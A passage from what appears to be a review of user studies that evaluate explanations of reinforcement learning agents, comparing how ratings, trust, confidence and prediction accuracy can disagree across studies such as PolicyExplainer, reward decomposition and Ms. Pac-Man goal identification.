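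They still see a use for ratings, which may indicate whether people would adopt a tool and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. *XRL-Bench* (2024) gives a different reason for caution about human judgements, which is that people favour simple explanations and may reward persuasiveness. Its benchmark relies on automatic measures such as fidelity. But fidelity does not measure whether anyone has understood the explanation. Testing people's predictions can expose a persuasive but false rule, because people who believe it will predict wrongly.

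### Charts compared with text

Mishra and colleagues evaluated PolicyExplainer mainly through ratings. The program displays the conditions for each action as coloured lines running through the relevant features. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and displays the rules for both. For a "when" question, it shows the three rules that cover the most states.

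Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared the system with text answers produced by Hayes and Shah's method. Each student used both systems on the taxi task, in varying order, and answered nine questions with each. They indicated when they thought they understood an explanation, then described it to the experimenter.

Students rated PolicyExplainer significantly better than the text for understanding, trust and mental effort. Its lowest rating for understanding was higher than the text's highest. For "why" questions, students took 40 seconds on average with the charts and 98 with the text. For "when" questions, the times were almost equal, at about 56 seconds. The text times leave out several attempts that students abandoned, so they understate the difficulty.

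The text was clearly harder to use, but its format may not be the only reason. The text also listed every condition for an action, while PolicyExplainer selected a few and offered other panels for context. Students who finished reading interpreted both kinds of explanation correctly. Mishra and colleagues did not ask them to predict the agent's actions in new states, so the study does not show whether the students learned more about the agent from the text or from PolicyExplainer.

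Mishra and colleagues also demonstrated the program to three researchers who study HIV and vaccines. The three found it easier to use than the text and liked being able to ask "why not". The sessions were guided and did not test whether the experts could spot a bad recommendation.

### When the measures disagree

Time, perceived difficulty and accuracy can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. Narayanan and colleagues recorded all three for participants who read decision trees with or without references to Alice's moves. When both trees were large, people answered faster with the complete tree but did not rate it significantly easier. When both were small, they rated the complete tree easier but were not significantly faster.

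Accuracy differed most when the complete tree was small and the contrastive one large, with 83% of predictions correct for the complete tree and 72% for the contrastive one. With about 50 answers per condition, the study could easily miss a real difference of that size. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 87 recruits because they failed the practice questions twice, so the results may not apply to people who find such trees difficult.

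*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could both predict an agent's decisions and describe how it made them. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map. One group saw reward bars, which split the agent's Q-values by kind of reward. Another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the game and the score. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation for it, and described the agent's method at the end.

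People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Reward bars also helped people notice a fault. The agent predicted penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned its values while still making random exploratory moves. Only eight people pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars.

Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. Descriptions earned credit for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. A participant could earn that credit by repeating the idea, without knowing what the agent would do next.

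The predictions showed no such consistent benefit. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of these, people without explanations could easily guess the agent's rule of attacking the enemy with the lowest health. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

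However, nobody who saw only the reward bars predicted a decision that depended on the agent's own health. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's health mattered. An average over all 14 decisions would hide both effects.

### Answers matched to the test

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward bars with moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS. Participants saw either those moments or a random sample of the agent's play, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards each agent valued more. After screening, 127 people completed a study with driving agents and 159 completed one with agents playing Ms. Pac-Man.

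The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Ms. Pac-Man when people had no bars, but not in the driving task. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though it may have helped with finer distinctions. For a driving agent that valued speed slightly more than changing lanes, average accuracy was 55% with both explanations, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% or less without bars.

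Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they displayed rewards and the question was about rewards. The same people might have learned much less from the bars about where the agent would steer next. The agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the bars may have predicted rewards that the agents would never collect.

In the driving study, people who saw the bars were more accurate than those who did not, but the groups did not differ in how confident or satisfied they felt. Ratings alone would not have shown the main benefit of the bars, much as they did not show the benefit of the combined explanations in the COViz study.

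People may also rate an ineffective explanation highly. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people one game screen at a time with an explanation of an agent's decision, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Everyone saw all four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

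| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated ease (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with these was second highest. Most of their correct answers with the expected rewards were for the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. Their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance.

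People who saw the sentence felt "very confident" in 48 of their answers, but only 21% of those were right. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the parts of the screen they found important would also be important to the network.

### Satisfaction and trust

An explanation can satisfy someone without improving their predictions of the agent's behavior. For example, "I am moving left" is easy to understand but doesn't help someone predict what the agent will do in other states. An explanation may also confirm what the person already expected, or describe one state too specifically to help with the next.

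Another weakness of trust ratings is that more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Suppose people rate their trust in a good agent at 4.5 out of 7 and in a bad one at 3.5. After reading explanations, they raise these ratings to 6 and 5.5. Average trust has risen by 1.75 points, but the gap between the agents has halved, so people have become worse at telling them apart.

Mishra and colleagues present higher trust as a benefit of PolicyExplainer, but they did not compare trust in good and bad agents. The confident wrong answers in Towers and colleagues' study suggest that misplaced trust is a real risk, although that study measured confidence in a judgement, not trust in an agent. Olson and colleagues came closer to this comparison by asking people to identify a flawed agent, which the generated screens helped them do.

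A cart-pole study could test trust directly. Participants would read explanations of two agents, one that follows the pole and one that follows the lamp, and then choose which to run after an engineer disconnects the lamp. If both explanations mentioned only the pole, people might be equally satisfied with them, and about half would probably choose the agent that follows the lamp, which would drop the pole.
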